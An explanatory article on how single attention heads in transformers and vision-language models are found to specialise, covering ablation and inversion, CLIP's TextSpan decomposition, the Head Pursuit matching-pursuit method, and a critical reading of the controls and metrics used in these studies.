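# Attention-head specialisation in generative multimodal transformers: how it is detected and what it can improve

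## What does an attention head do, and what does it mean for one to specialise?

Attention-head specialisation is the tendency of single attention heads in a transformer to handle one kind of content or perform one kind of operation. The transformer is the neural-network design behind today's language models and many multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. It processes its input as a sequence of tokens (for text, words or pieces of words), and an attention head is the component that carries information from one token's position to another's. Large models have many heads. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined four vision-language models, each with 1,152 heads in 36 layers of 32.

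Researchers have reported heads that favour numbers, country names or grammatical relations, and others that copy a phrase out of a long document. They hope that knowing which heads carry an ability could let them strengthen, correct or remove it without retraining the whole model. But "specialised" refers to several different findings in this literature, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of what a head computes.

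### One token through one attention layer

A language model first turns each token into a vector, a list of a few hundred to tens of thousands of numbers, depending on the model's size. This vector starts the residual stream at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a running sum that does no processing itself; each block takes a linear projection of the stream, performs a computation on it, and adds the result back. Attention layers, which move information between positions, alternate with feed-forward layers (also called MLPs), which work on each position separately.

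Suppose the input is "The bus is red. The colour of the bus is", and the model has to produce the next word. The position that matters is the last one, $p$, with residual stream vector $x_p$. A head has four matrices, which training has fixed: $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. It multiplies $x_p$ by $W_Q$ to get a query, and it multiplies the vector $x_j$ at each position $j$ up to $p$ by $W_K$ to get a key. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score for that position, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

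$$A_{p,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_p)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $d_h$ is the length of the query vector, 128 in the models of Park and colleagues. In the example, a head might give "red" a weight of 0.9 and spread the remaining 0.1 over the other tokens. Next the head multiplies every $x_j$ by $W_V$ to get a value vector, and mixes the values in proportion to the weights:

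$$r_p = \sum_j A_{p,j}\, W_V x_j$$

Finally $W_O$ projects this short vector back up to the full width of the stream. The result, $W_O r_p$, is the head output. With $H$ heads working in parallel, the layer as a whole does this:

$$x_p \;\leftarrow\; x_p + \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h\, r_p^h$$

Textbooks usually present the last step as stacking the vectors $r_p^1, \dots, r_p^H$ into one long vector and multiplying it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is exactly the same calculation, because splitting the large matrix into $H$ blocks, one per head, turns the product into the sum above. This makes it possible to study single heads. A researcher can record one head's term over thousands of inputs and check which words it resembles, or delete it while leaving every other term in that layer unchanged.

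Although each head's direct contribution is a separable term in the sum, its eventual effect on the answer also depends on the rest of the model. Later layers take the total as their input, so changing one head's term alters the queries, keys and values of the heads in those layers. Transformers also rescale the stream before each block (layer normalisation) by an amount that depends on the whole sum. Elhage and colleagues leave this step out of their equations for simplicity.

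In these equations, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine where a head takes information from, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it takes and in what form it passes that on. You can infer little about one pair of matrices from the other. When researchers say that a head "attends to" or "reads from" a position and "writes" to the stream, these verbs are shorthand for multiplications by the two pairs.

### How pictures get in and words come out

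Here, a vision-language model (VLM) means a language model that receives an image as a series of vectors and answers in text. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, which has a simple version of this structure. A separate image encoder, CLIP, turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, and a trained projection matrix converts each vector to the length of a word embedding. The language model receives the converted vectors, called image tokens, in the same sequence as the words, so its heads can attend to a patch of the picture just as they attend to a word.

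Newer models are a little more complicated. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes replacing the single matrix with a two-layer network that compresses each 2×2 block of features into one image token. The model also feeds features from several depths of the image encoder into several layers of the language model, a technique called DeepStack. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the Granite models as doing something similar. Anyone tracing an image through such a model has to allow for the possibility that visual information in a middle layer did not pass through the attention heads below it.

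The unembedding matrix, at the output end of the model, has one row per token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies the final residual vector by this matrix to give each token a score (a logit), and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Each row is a direction in the same space as the heads' outputs, so a head output that points along the row for "red" directly raises the score of "red".

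The logit lens applies the same multiplication by the unembedding matrix to a vector from the middle of the network, or to the output of a single head, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. It requires no training. It works to the extent that directions keep their meaning from layer to layer, which is plausible because every block adds to the same stream, though in the early layers of some models the listed tokens make no sense. It also misses information that a head writes for later layers in a form that resembles no word. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) points out that the logit lens, which treats one vector at a time, amounts to a single step, on a single example, of a signal-processing algorithm called matching pursuit.

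### Three things "a colour head" can mean

Suppose a VLM is given a photograph of a red bus on a grey street and asked "What colour is the bus?", and someone reports a colour head in layer 20. The report might mean that the head attends to strongly coloured regions of the picture, that its output points towards the unembedding rows for colour words such as "red" and "blue", or that the model fails at colour questions without the head. These claims are easy to confuse, but each can be true when the other two are false.

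A head's attention weights could fall on the red paintwork of a bus while its value matrix extracts the outline of the object, so that its output favours "bus" or "vehicle". If other heads supply the colour, the model names the colour correctly with or without this one. An attention map would still make it look like a colour head.

Now suppose the head attends to the word "colour" in the question and raises the scores of all colour words by the same amount. It does write colour words, but it uses no information from the picture and does not favour "red" over "green". If three other heads do the same job, deleting this one changes no answers.

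A head can also be necessary for answering questions about colour without having any visible connection to colour. For example, a head in an early layer might copy "bus" from the middle of the question to its last token, where a later head uses it to form the query that finds the bus in the picture. Deleting the early head would make the later one attend to the street instead, so the model would answer "grey". The model would also fail to count the bus's windows, which is why a careful test measures other abilities alongside the one being studied.

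These cases are invented, but real heads can also rank differently by attention than by output. Park and colleagues ranked heads by how well they identified the relevant image among several, once using the heads' attention and once using their output. Only 35 to 47 heads appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. So a claim that a head is specialised means little unless we know how specialisation was measured.

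### Removing, inverting and amplifying a head

Testing whether a model depends on a head means interfering with it while the model runs. Most of the usual interventions fit into one formula, with a coefficient $\alpha_h$ in front of each head's term:

$$x_p \;\leftarrow\; x_p + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha_h\, W_O^h\, r_p^h$$

When every $\alpha_h$ is 1, the model is unchanged. Setting one to 0 removes that head, which is called zero-ablation. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, expressed this as a mask of zeros and ones over the sum. Mean ablation instead replaces the head's output with its average over many inputs. This removes the information the head contributes about the particular input but keeps the constant part of its output, which later layers may rely on.

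Sign inversion sets the coefficient to −1, so a head that normally raises the scores of colour words lowers them instead. Rescaling uses another constant, typically above 1 to amplify the head. Basile and colleagues tried both on 16 colour heads in LLaVA-NeXT, a later version of LLaVA. The unaltered model captioned one photograph as a small dachshund in a pink sweater. After inversion, the caption still mentioned the dachshund and the sweater but not the colour pink. With a coefficient of 5, the caption also described the dog as "black and brown".

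Inversion is a harsher intervention than ablation because it shifts the stream by twice the head's output and puts a misleading signal where ablation would leave none. A fall in accuracy after inversion shows that the head's output can influence the answer, but the model might have been just as accurate without the head. Basile and colleagues also note that inversion affects the stream directly and later layers indirectly.

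Any of these interventions needs a control, since damaging enough heads will hurt a model whatever those heads do. The control should be a random set of heads with the same number in each layer as the selected set, because layers differ in how much damage they tolerate. Michel and colleagues found that most layers of a translation model worked about as well with their single best head as with all sixteen. But when they left only one head in the last layer through which the decoder reads the source sentence, the model's score on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, fell by at least 13.5 points from 36. Selected heads that happened to sit in such a layer would look special compared with random heads from other layers. Basile and colleagues draw ten layer-matched random sets for each experiment and exclude the selected heads from all of them.

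### Early findings, 2019 to 2024

The first systematic evidence came from small translation models. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, found three recognisable types of head in the encoder, the half of the model that processes the source sentence: heads that attended to an adjacent word, heads that tracked a grammatical relation such as verb to subject, and one head in the first layer that attended to the rarest words. They then gave each head a trainable gate and penalised the model for every gate it kept open. On English–Russian translation, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the score by 0.15 BLEU, and the heads with recognisable roles were the last to be removed. Michel and colleagues removed heads from finished models with no further training. Of the 96 encoder heads in their translation model, only 8 changed the score significantly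 when removed singly, and half of those removals raised it. When they removed heads together, the translation model could lose about 20% and the language model BERT about 40% before performance fell sharply. Retraining probably explains much of the difference between the two papers' results. Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder while they pruned it, and saw some functions move to the surviving heads, so the model may have been using some of the 38 heads before it learned to do without them. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect some surplus heads. In its simplified attention model, a network with more heads than hidden features to track can lose nearly all the extra ones, keeping about one head per feature.

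Later work studied heads in text generators that perform a definite operation. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defined an induction head by two properties on repeated random text: it attends to the token that followed the current token last time, and its output raises that token's score. After "A B … A", such a head promotes "B". The definition covers both where the head attends and what it writes. The paper used ablation to test separately whether models depend on these heads. Its evidence that they drive learning from context was causal in small models and mostly correlational in large ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later tested Qwen2.5 models on an artificial sequence task. Zeroing all induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance, while zeroing as many random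 heads did little. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for heads that copy facts from long documents. The researchers hid a sentence in unrelated text, asked the model about it, and counted how often a head's most-attended token lay in that sentence and was also the token the model was producing. A head that does this for 9 of the 10 tokens in the hidden sentence scores 0.9. Only 3–6% of heads scored above 0.1, and masking the top 50 severely impaired retrieval, while masking 50 random heads did far less harm. Researchers still use the score, for instance in *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026). However, it does not measure the head's output, so a head can score highly by attending to the right word while other heads write it.

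## How were heads in image encoders first described in words?

In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) studied heads in CLIP's image encoder, which LLaVA uses to turn pictures into features. They collected a head's outputs over many images, then searched a few thousand sentences for the ones that best described how those outputs varied. Unlike induction and retrieval scores, this method does not require a researcher to think of a role for the head in advance.

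CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and both produce vectors in the same space. Training pulls each image's vector towards the vector for its own caption and pushes it away from the vectors for the other captions in the batch. The trained model doesn't generate text, but it can classify images without further training. The user encodes "An image of a Chihuahua" and a similar sentence for every other class, then picks the sentence whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's vector.

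### An image's vector as a sum

The image encoder is a transformer that cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a token. It adds one extra token, the class token, and multiplies that token's final residual stream vector by a matrix $P$ to get the image's vector $M(I)$. Since every block adds its output to the stream, $M(I)$ is also a sum:

$$M(I) = \sum_{l,h} c^{l,h}(I) + \text{MLP terms} + \text{starting term}$$

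$$c^{l,h}(I) = \sum_i A^{l,h}_{\mathrm{cls},i}\; P\, W_O^{l,h}\, W_V^{l,h}\, x_i^{l}$$

Here $c^{l,h}$ is the direct contribution of head $h$ in layer $l$, which is its output at the class token multiplied by $P$. Each contribution splits further into one piece for each patch and one for the class token, indexed by $i$. The sum also has to account for layer normalisation, which for any one image only rescales and shifts the stream by amounts that a researcher can record while the model runs. Gandelsman and colleagues fold those amounts into the terms of the sum.

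Each $c^{l,h}$ lies in the space that images and sentences share, so it has a dot product with the vector $t$ of any sentence, and these dot products add up to the total:

$$t\cdot M(I) = \sum_{l,h} t\cdot c^{l,h}(I) + \dots$$

If "An image of a Chihuahua" wins for some photograph, you can read off how much of its score came from each head.

The researchers tested which terms matter by replacing them with their averages over ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Replacing every MLP term at once lowered the accuracy of the ViT-L version of CLIP from 75.25% to 74.12%. Replacing the attention terms in all but the last four layers also made little difference, but replacing those in the last four ruined the model's accuracy. They therefore concentrated on the 64 heads in those four layers.

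This test edits only the final sum, so it misses any effect an early head has through later heads. Gandelsman and colleagues list such indirect effects as a limitation.

### TextSpan step by step

TextSpan is their algorithm for finding the sentences. For one head, it works like this:

1. Run $K$ images through the model and stack the head's contributions as the rows of a matrix $C$.
2. Encode a pool of candidate descriptions with CLIP's text encoder, and project each one onto the span of $C$, the subspace that the head's outputs occupy. Call the results $R_1, R_2, \dots$
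3. Take the dot product of each $R_j$ with every row of $C$, and compute the variance of the $K$ results.
4. Keep the description with the highest variance, $j^* = \arg\max_j \mathrm{Var}_k(R_j\cdot C_k)$.
5. Remove that direction from every row of $C$, and do the same to every description:

$$C_k \leftarrow C_k - \frac{C_k\cdot R_{j^*}}{\|R_{j^*}\|^2}\,R_{j^*}$$

6. Go back to step 3 until there are $m$ descriptions.

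The variance criterion ignores anything a head adds equally to every image. The removal step keeps near-synonyms from filling the list. Once "Image with a red color" has been chosen, a sentence about crimson can explain little of the remaining variance. Principal component analysis (PCA) would capture more variance with the same number of directions, but it doesn't describe those directions in words. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) identifies TextSpan as a slightly modified version of SOMP, the signal-processing algorithm that researchers later applied to text generators.

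Gandelsman and colleagues got the candidate descriptions from ChatGPT. They asked it for general descriptions of images, then for more examples of patterns they had noticed in its first answers, such as colours and letters. This gave them 3,498 sentences.

As a check, they replaced each late head's contribution with its projection onto 60 chosen descriptions and everything else with averages. Accuracy was 72.77%, against 75.25% for the intact model. The reduction is smaller than the 768 dimensions to 60 that they describe, because a head in this model builds its output from a value vector of 64 numbers, so its outputs vary in only about 64 directions. The comparison with other candidate pools is more informative. Common English words and random vectors both gave lower accuracy at every size tried, from 10 to 60 per head.

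### Which heads got a clear role?

Some heads have an obvious theme. The top five descriptions for one head were of photographs taken in Arizona, Alberta, Rio de Janeiro, Cyprus and Seoul, and the researchers labelled it "geo-locations". The descriptions for another, labelled "counting", included groups of four and six subjects and the numbers 3, 10 and fifteen. Other heads had themes such as animals, shapes, textures, colours, everyday locations such as subway stations, and single letters. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) notes that other researchers have since reported letter-reading heads in CLIP's late layers too.

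The labels match the images reasonably well. The pictures that Gandelsman and colleagues retrieved as the best matches for a head's top description did fit it. In one location head, the direction for "Photo taken in Paris, France" drew on the patches that contained the Eiffel Tower. Maiorca compared the heads' outputs on ImageNet with their outputs on other datasets. The counting head responded strongly to two collections of digit images, and a head for shades of grey behaved very differently on greyscale drawings. He also found that for the letters head, the single direction of greatest variance yields almost the same sentences as TextSpan, whereas other heads' roles seem to be spread over several directions.

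Many heads have no clear theme, though. The top five descriptions for head 12 in layer 20 are grainy old film, a detailed illustration, a beach sunset and the numbers 10 and 5. Gandelsman and colleagues offer three possible explanations: the head has no coherent role, the pool lacks the right description, or several heads share a role that appears only when you combine their outputs. The pool is a concern because its extra sentences about colours and letters gave colour and letter heads a better chance of a clear label than heads whose role nobody had thought to describe. Looking at smaller components may not solve the problem. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) examined pairs of one neuron and one head in another CLIP architecture, and some pairs still mixed several concepts.

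In *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024) counted the heads with a clear role in the model studied in the 2023 paper, which gave no such count. ChatGPT proposed a label for each head from its top five descriptions, and the researchers judged by hand whether at least three of the five descriptions fitted the label. About 36 of the 64 late heads met this threshold.

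### Two uses: misleading backgrounds and segmentation

Waterbirds is a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Models tend to mistake a landbird over water for a waterbird, and vice versa. Gandelsman and colleagues had labelled some heads as location heads. They replaced the direct contributions of all these heads with averages, which raised ViT-L's accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background from 47.7% to 72.9%, and its overall accuracy from 73.1% to 84.2%.

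As a control, they removed ten random heads, repeated this five times, and reported the best result, 57.7%. The best random removal therefore gains ten points, and the labels account for roughly the other fifteen. Taking the best of five favours the control, but the paper does not mention matching the random heads by layer. The gains were smaller in the other two models. In ViT-B-16, removing the location heads raised accuracy on the worst combination from 45.6% to 57.5%, compared with 52.3% for the best random removal. In ViT-H-14, it raised accuracy from 37.2% to 43.3%, compared with 37.0% for the best random removal.

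In ViT-H, removing the heads also lowered accuracy on waterbirds over water from 69.8% to 62.3%. The approach requires knowing beforehand that the background is the misleading cue. A later method, ResiDual, learns how much weight to give each direction inside a head instead of removing whole heads.

The other application is segmentation, marking the pixels that belong to an object. For each patch, the researchers added up the pieces from all heads and took the dot product with a sentence naming the class. They subtracted the average heatmap over all classes, then applied a threshold to separate object from background. On 4,276 ImageNet pictures with annotated outlines, the method classified 75.21% of pixels correctly, against 70.27% for GradCAM, the best of the earlier methods they compared. Its mean overlap with the true outline was 54.50, against 47.47 for the best earlier method. Because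 the method adds up all heads, it doesn't use their individual roles, so these results support the decomposition but provide no evidence about the labels.

### Scoring how well a head's descriptions agree

Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Pruning the Paradox*, automated the hand judgement with the Concept Consistency Score. It uses a head's top five TextSpan descriptions and a one-word label from ChatGPT, which is prompted with a few hand-labelled heads as examples. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet each judge whether each description fits the label. The score is the number of descriptions that all three models accept, from 0 to 5. One of the researchers rated 100 descriptions by hand, and these ratings agreed closely with the models' ratings (Cohen's kappa above 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement).

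The automatic judges nevertheless passed far more heads than the hand judgements of 2024 did. This table converts the shares reported in the two papers into numbers of heads:

| CLIP model (training data) | Late heads | At least 3 of 5 fit, by hand | At least 3 of 5 fit, automatic | All 5 fit, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 (OpenAI) | 48 | 21 | 36 | 8 |
| ViT-B-32 (DataComp) | 48 | 7 | 30 | 11 |
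| ViT-B-16 (OpenAI) | 48 | 17 | 38 | 10 |
| ViT-B-16 (LAION) | 48 | 8 | 37 | 13 |
| ViT-L-14 (OpenAI) | 64 | 29 | 42 | 16 |
| ViT-L-14 (LAION) | 64 | 36 | 54 | 21 |

ChatGPT may have proposed different labels the second time, which could explain some of the gap. Vague labels are another likely reason. One of the 21 top-scoring heads in the last row is labelled "Descriptive", a label that would fit almost any sentence about a picture. Its descriptions in Gandelsman and colleagues' listing include an inquisitive facial expression, a big object and a reflective landscape. A perfect score therefore doesn't guarantee that a head has a narrow role. The counting head does have a narrow role, but it is not among the 21.

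### What happened when high-scoring heads were pruned

Madasu and colleagues set the attention weights of selected heads to zero. Unlike the Waterbirds edit, this also changes what later layers receive. The largest effects were in ViT-B-16 (OpenAI). On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, pruning the heads that scored 5 lowered accuracy from 68.22% to 51.70%, while pruning those that scored 0 or 1 lowered it to 65.38%. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, pruning the high-scoring heads lowered accuracy from 49.85% to 25.49%, while pruning the low-scoring heads lowered it to 47.27%. Larger models were more robust, and ViT-L-14 (LAION) fell only from 83.37% to 80.07% on CIFAR-100.

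These comparisons are somewhat unfair because there are usually many more high scorers than low scorers, with 10 against 4 in the first model and 21 against 3 in the second. The two groups are closest in size in ViT-L-14 (OpenAI), with 16 against 11, and ViT-B-32 (DataComp), with 11 against 8. In these two models, pruning the low scorers did slightly more damage than pruning the high scorers on CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset related to CIFAR-100.

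The researchers also pruned the same number of random heads, excluding the high scorers, and report that this did much less damage. This comparison controls for the number of heads pruned, but they do not describe matching the sets by layer. In ViT-B-16 (OpenAI), six of the ten high scorers are in the final layer, while ten heads drawn at random from the rest would include fewer than two from that layer on average. Some of the damage from pruning the high scorers could therefore be due to their layer rather than to how consistent their descriptions are.

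Their experiment with single concepts is stronger evidence. Pruning high-scoring location heads in ViT-B-16 lowered its accuracy from 22.81% to 14.09% at naming the country where a photograph was taken, while pruning heads for unrelated concepts had little effect. The paper lists only one high-scoring head labelled "Locations" for the OpenAI version of this model.

Madasu and colleagues also argue that high-scoring heads carry social bias. They gave CLIP neutral prompts such as "A photo of biologist" for 104 occupations and used a metric called MaxSkew to measure whether the best-matching faces over-represented one race or gender. On the FairFace dataset, pruning these heads in ViT-B-16 (OpenAI) reduced the skew by race from 64.61 to 55.55 and by gender from 40.19 to 38.21. The reductions were mostly much smaller in other models, and in ViT-L-14 (OpenAI) the skew by race rose slightly, from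 59.28 to 59.75. On a second dataset, skew by gender fell from 4.05 to 1.22 in one model and rose from 0.81 to 2.03 in another.

The bias tables don't report results for removing random heads. Removing any heads may make the model worse at matching faces to occupations in general, which would make its results less skewed. The evidence fits the claim that these heads carry bias, but it doesn't show that they carry more of it than other heads.

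### Why TextSpan needs changing for text generators

TextSpan relies on CLIP's text encoder, which maps any sentence to a direction in the space where the heads' contributions lie. A text generator has no such encoder, so Basile and colleagues use the rows of the unembedding matrix as candidates instead. This limits the descriptions to single tokens, such as "December" or "British", and excludes phrases such as "Image taken from a distance".

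CLIP also produces one vector per image, taken from a single position. A generator has a residual stream at every token of the prompt and the answer, so a researcher has to choose which positions to collect head outputs from. To label heads in the language model Mistral-7B, Basile and colleagues averaged each head's output over the tokens of the prompt. The late heads in CLIP account for nearly all of its output, but this may not be true of the heads in a generator. Earlier studies that Basile and colleagues cite located factual associations mainly in the MLPs of middle layers.

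The 2023 labels are of limited help even in a VLM that uses CLIP as its image encoder. They describe what each head adds to the class token, but LLaVA's language model receives the patch vectors, after a trained projection has mapped them from CLIP's space into the language model's.

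## How does matching pursuit find the heads behind a concept in a generative model?

Head Pursuit, which Basile and colleagues presented at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, finds words that describe a head's output. It can also rank every head in the model by how much of the head's output is accounted for by a given list of words, such as the names of colours. It does both with SOMP (Simultaneous Orthogonal Matching Pursuit), a signal-processing algorithm that rebuilds many vectors at once from a few fixed directions. Basile and colleagues trace SOMP to a method for single signals that Mallat and Zhang published in 1993. Tropp, Gilbert and Strauss described the version for many signals in 2006.

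### The algorithm step by step

The researchers run $n$ inputs through the model and record one output vector per input for the head they are studying. These vectors are the rows of a matrix $H$, which has $d$ columns, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream. The dictionary $D$ is the unembedding matrix, and its $v$ rows are the atoms. In Mistral-7B, $d$ is 4,096 and $v$ is 32,000. The aim is to find coefficients $W$ such that

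$$H \approx W D$$

With 32,000 atoms in a space of 4,096 dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to rebuild $H$ almost perfectly, and most of them would not help us understand the head. SOMP therefore allows only a few columns of $W$ to be nonzero. Each column corresponds to one token, so all the inputs must share the same few tokens, though each input has its own coefficients. Because the tokens are shared, the result describes the head and not just one input.

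There are too many sets of 50 tokens out of 32,000 to test them all, so the algorithm adds one token at a time. It keeps a set $S$ of chosen atoms, which starts empty, and a matrix $R$, which starts equal to $H$ and holds the part of $H$ not yet explained. Signal-processing papers call $R$ the residual, but it is unrelated to the residual stream.

1. Take the dot product of every atom with every row of $R$, and add up the absolute values for each atom. Choose the atom with the largest total:

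$$p = \arg\max_j \sum_{i=1}^{n} |D_j \cdot R_i|$$

2. Add $p$ to $S$.
3. Refit all the coefficients by least squares, using the original outputs and only the chosen atoms, $D_S$:

$$W = \arg\min_{W} \|H - W D_S\|_F$$

The subscript $F$ marks the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared entries.

4. Update the residual to $R = H - W D_S$.
5. Stop after a fixed number of steps, typically 50. Otherwise go back to step 1.

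After each refit, the residual is orthogonal to every chosen atom, so those atoms then score zero and, as in TextSpan, their near-synonyms score low. But TextSpan selects by variance rather than by the sum of absolute dot products used here.

Step 3 needs care in an implementation based on the paper, because the paper's equations include the newest atom in the refit, but its pseudocode uses the set from before that atom was added. Maiorca, a co-author, gives a corrected version in his thesis.

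### An example with three words

Suppose the residual stream has three dimensions and the vocabulary has three words, whose atoms are $(1, 0, 0)$ for "red", $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ for "blue" and $(0, 0, 1)$ for "seven". The atoms for the two colours overlap, as atoms for related words often do. A head produces the output $(3, 0, 0.5)$ for one input and $(1.2, 1.6, 0.5)$ for another.

In the first step, "red" has dot products of 3 and 1.2 with the two outputs, so its total is 4.2. The totals for the first two steps are:

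| | red | blue | seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| Step 2 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.0 |

Matching pursuit picks "red" first, with coefficients of 3 and 1.2. The squared entries of the two outputs add up to 13.5, and "red" accounts for $3^2 + 1.2^2 = 10.44$ of that, or 77%. This leaves $(0, 0, 0.5)$ for the first input and $(0, 1.6, 0.5)$ for the second.

The second step selects "blue", and the refit then changes a coefficient set in the first step. The second output is exactly twice "blue" except in its last entry, so its "blue" coefficient becomes 2 and its "red" coefficient falls from 1.2 to 0. Without the refit, the algorithm would still describe the second output as partly red because it selected "red" first. The two colours together explain 13 of the 13.5, or 96%. A third step would add "seven" and explain the rest.

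The result also depends on the lengths of the atoms, which all equal 1 here. Suppose the atom for "red" were half as long, $(0.5, 0, 0)$. The first step would pick "blue", by 3.8 to 2.1, and the second would narrowly pick "seven", by 1.0 to 0.96. "Red" would drop from first place to third even though the head's outputs had not changed. Textbook descriptions of matching pursuit avoid this by giving every atom length 1. The published pseudocode for Head Pursuit does not do this, and the rows of an unembedding matrix generally differ in length, so tokens with long rows are favoured.

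### Why one step on one input is the logit lens

If there is only one input, $H$ is a single vector $h$, and the first step chooses the token with the largest $|D_j \cdot h|$. The logit lens lists the tokens with the largest $D_j \cdot h$. The only difference is the absolute value, which means matching pursuit can select a token with a strongly negative score. Basile and colleagues therefore describe their method as extending the logit lens to many inputs at once and to several directions in turn.

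The second extension removes repetition. For the output $(3, 0, 0.5)$, the logit lens gives "red" a score of 3, "blue" 1.8 and "seven" 0.5, so it lists "blue" second, even though all of the 1.8 comes from the overlap between "blue" and "red". Matching pursuit on the same vector chooses "red" first and subtracts its contribution, which leaves "blue" with a score of zero. It then chooses "seven", the only other thing in the output.

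### Four heads in Mistral-7B

Basile and colleagues gave Mistral-7B trivia questions from TriviaQA and ran SOMP on its heads with the whole vocabulary as the dictionary. For comparison, they also made logit-lens lists by recording the five highest-scoring tokens for each question and keeping the five that came up most often. These are the results for four heads, with layers and heads numbered from zero. Tokens that seem to appear twice are separate vocabulary entries that look the same in print.

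| Head | Researchers' label | SOMP | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 18, head 27 | Politics | COVID, Soviet, Obama, Biden, Clinton | vaccine, Covid, pandemic, COVID, Soviet |
| Layer 24, head 20 | Nationality | British, American, European, German, English | American, Americans, California, America, American |
| Layer 25, head 14 | Months | December, July, April, October, February | Sunday, breakfast, Oct, October, February |
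| Layer 30, head 28 | Numbers | 9, 1, 3, 7, five | 8, u, u, n, 9 |

SOMP's advantage over the logit lens is clearest in the nationality head. The logit lens mostly returns variants of "America", which could lead you to label this a head for the United States. SOMP accounts for that direction with one token, then selects "British", "European" and "German".

I don't think the logit-lens list is worse for the politics head. Four of its five tokens concern the pandemic, which suggests that this head favoured pandemic words most often. SOMP covers that theme with one token, "COVID", and its other tokens are politicians' names and "Soviet". The label "Politics" fits the SOMP list, but a person who had seen both lists might have chosen "news topics". SOMP's list also has no weights, so a reader cannot tell whether "Clinton" explains nearly as much as "COVID" or hardly anything.

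The stray letters in the last logit-lens list may also matter, because all the numerals in the table are single characters, and a head that promotes any single character would look partly like a number head. The word "five" in the SOMP list supports the researchers' label, but it is only one token.

Basile and colleagues chose these heads as examples from the model's 1,024. They don't report how many heads produce lists this coherent, so the table doesn't show how common such heads are.

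### Ranking every head for one concept

Searching 1,024 lists for colour words would be slow, and a head could write colours without having them among its top five tokens. For a chosen concept, Basile and colleagues therefore keep only the rows of $D$ that belong to words for it. They run SOMP on every head with this smaller dictionary, $D_C$, and rank the heads by the share of the head's output that it explains. They call this share explained variance. Calculated as in the example above, it is

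$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\|H - W D_C\|_F^2}{\|H\|_F^2}$$

In the example, a colour dictionary of "red" and "blue" scores 96% and a number dictionary containing only "seven" scores 4%, so this head would rank high for colours and low for numbers.

The words can come from several sources. For country names, Basile and colleagues kept the matching tokens. For image classification, they used the class names or keywords that another VLM produced from the images. For captions, they took lists of colour and sentiment words from earlier research and wrote their own list of quantity words.

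The greedy search in SOMP affects a head's score only when the concept list is long. Ten digit words allow at most ten useful steps, so a 50-step run uses all of them, and the score is the share of the head's outputs that lies in the space those ten atoms span. For the same reason, unequal atom lengths can reorder the list of words for a head but cannot change its score on a short concept list.

There is some evidence that the ranking is stable. Basile and colleagues selected the top 16 heads in LLaVA-NeXT for each of six image datasets and measured the overlap between the selections. Two datasets of satellite and aerial pictures shared many heads. So did MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), even though their pictures are very different. Part of the overlap between the digit datasets comes from the method itself, since both have the same ten classes and so presumably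 the same dictionary.

Ranking the heads produces a top 16 for any dictionary, even one made of random words, so the list alone can't show that a model has colour heads. Basile and colleagues rely on interventions for that evidence. In most of their tests, inverting the selected heads affected the target concept more than inverting random heads from the same layers.

### What the score leaves out

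To compute explained variance, one usually subtracts the head's average output first, so that the score measures how its outputs differ between inputs. The example above skips this step. With the average subtracted, the two outputs become $(0.9, -0.8, 0)$ and $(-0.9, 0.8, 0)$. The 0.5 in the last place disappears because it was the same for both inputs. The colour dictionary now explains 100% of the variance and the number dictionary 0%.

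The difference matters more for a head whose main output is constant. Suppose a head adds the same amount of "red" and "blue" whatever the picture shows. Without centring, the colour dictionary explains all of the head's output, so the head ranks at the top. With centring, the output has no variance to explain. Such a head could make a model mention colours more often, so finding it may help someone who wants to control the number of colour words, but it would mislead someone looking for the heads that the model uses to identify the colour of a bus.

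The published pseudocode starts from $R = H$ and does not subtract a mean, which suggests that the heads are ranked using uncentred data. But the paper gives no formula for explained variance, and the data could be centred before the algorithm starts.

The score also does not distinguish heads that promote a concept from heads that suppress it. Because step 1 uses absolute values and the coefficients in $W$ can be negative, reversing the sign of every output leaves the score unchanged. A head that lowers the scores of colour words gets the same rank as one that raises them by the same amount. Such suppressing heads are plausible, since Basile and colleagues mention earlier work on heads that suppress repeated words. Inverting one should produce more colour words. The signs of the coefficients in $W$ would separate the two cases, but the ranking does not use them.

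The score also doesn't depend on the size of a head's outputs. If we divide both outputs in the example by 100, the colour dictionary still explains 96%, but the head's direct effect on the word scores falls to a hundredth of what it was. A head with small outputs that encode almost nothing but colours can therefore outrank a head with larger outputs that does more to determine which colour the model names.

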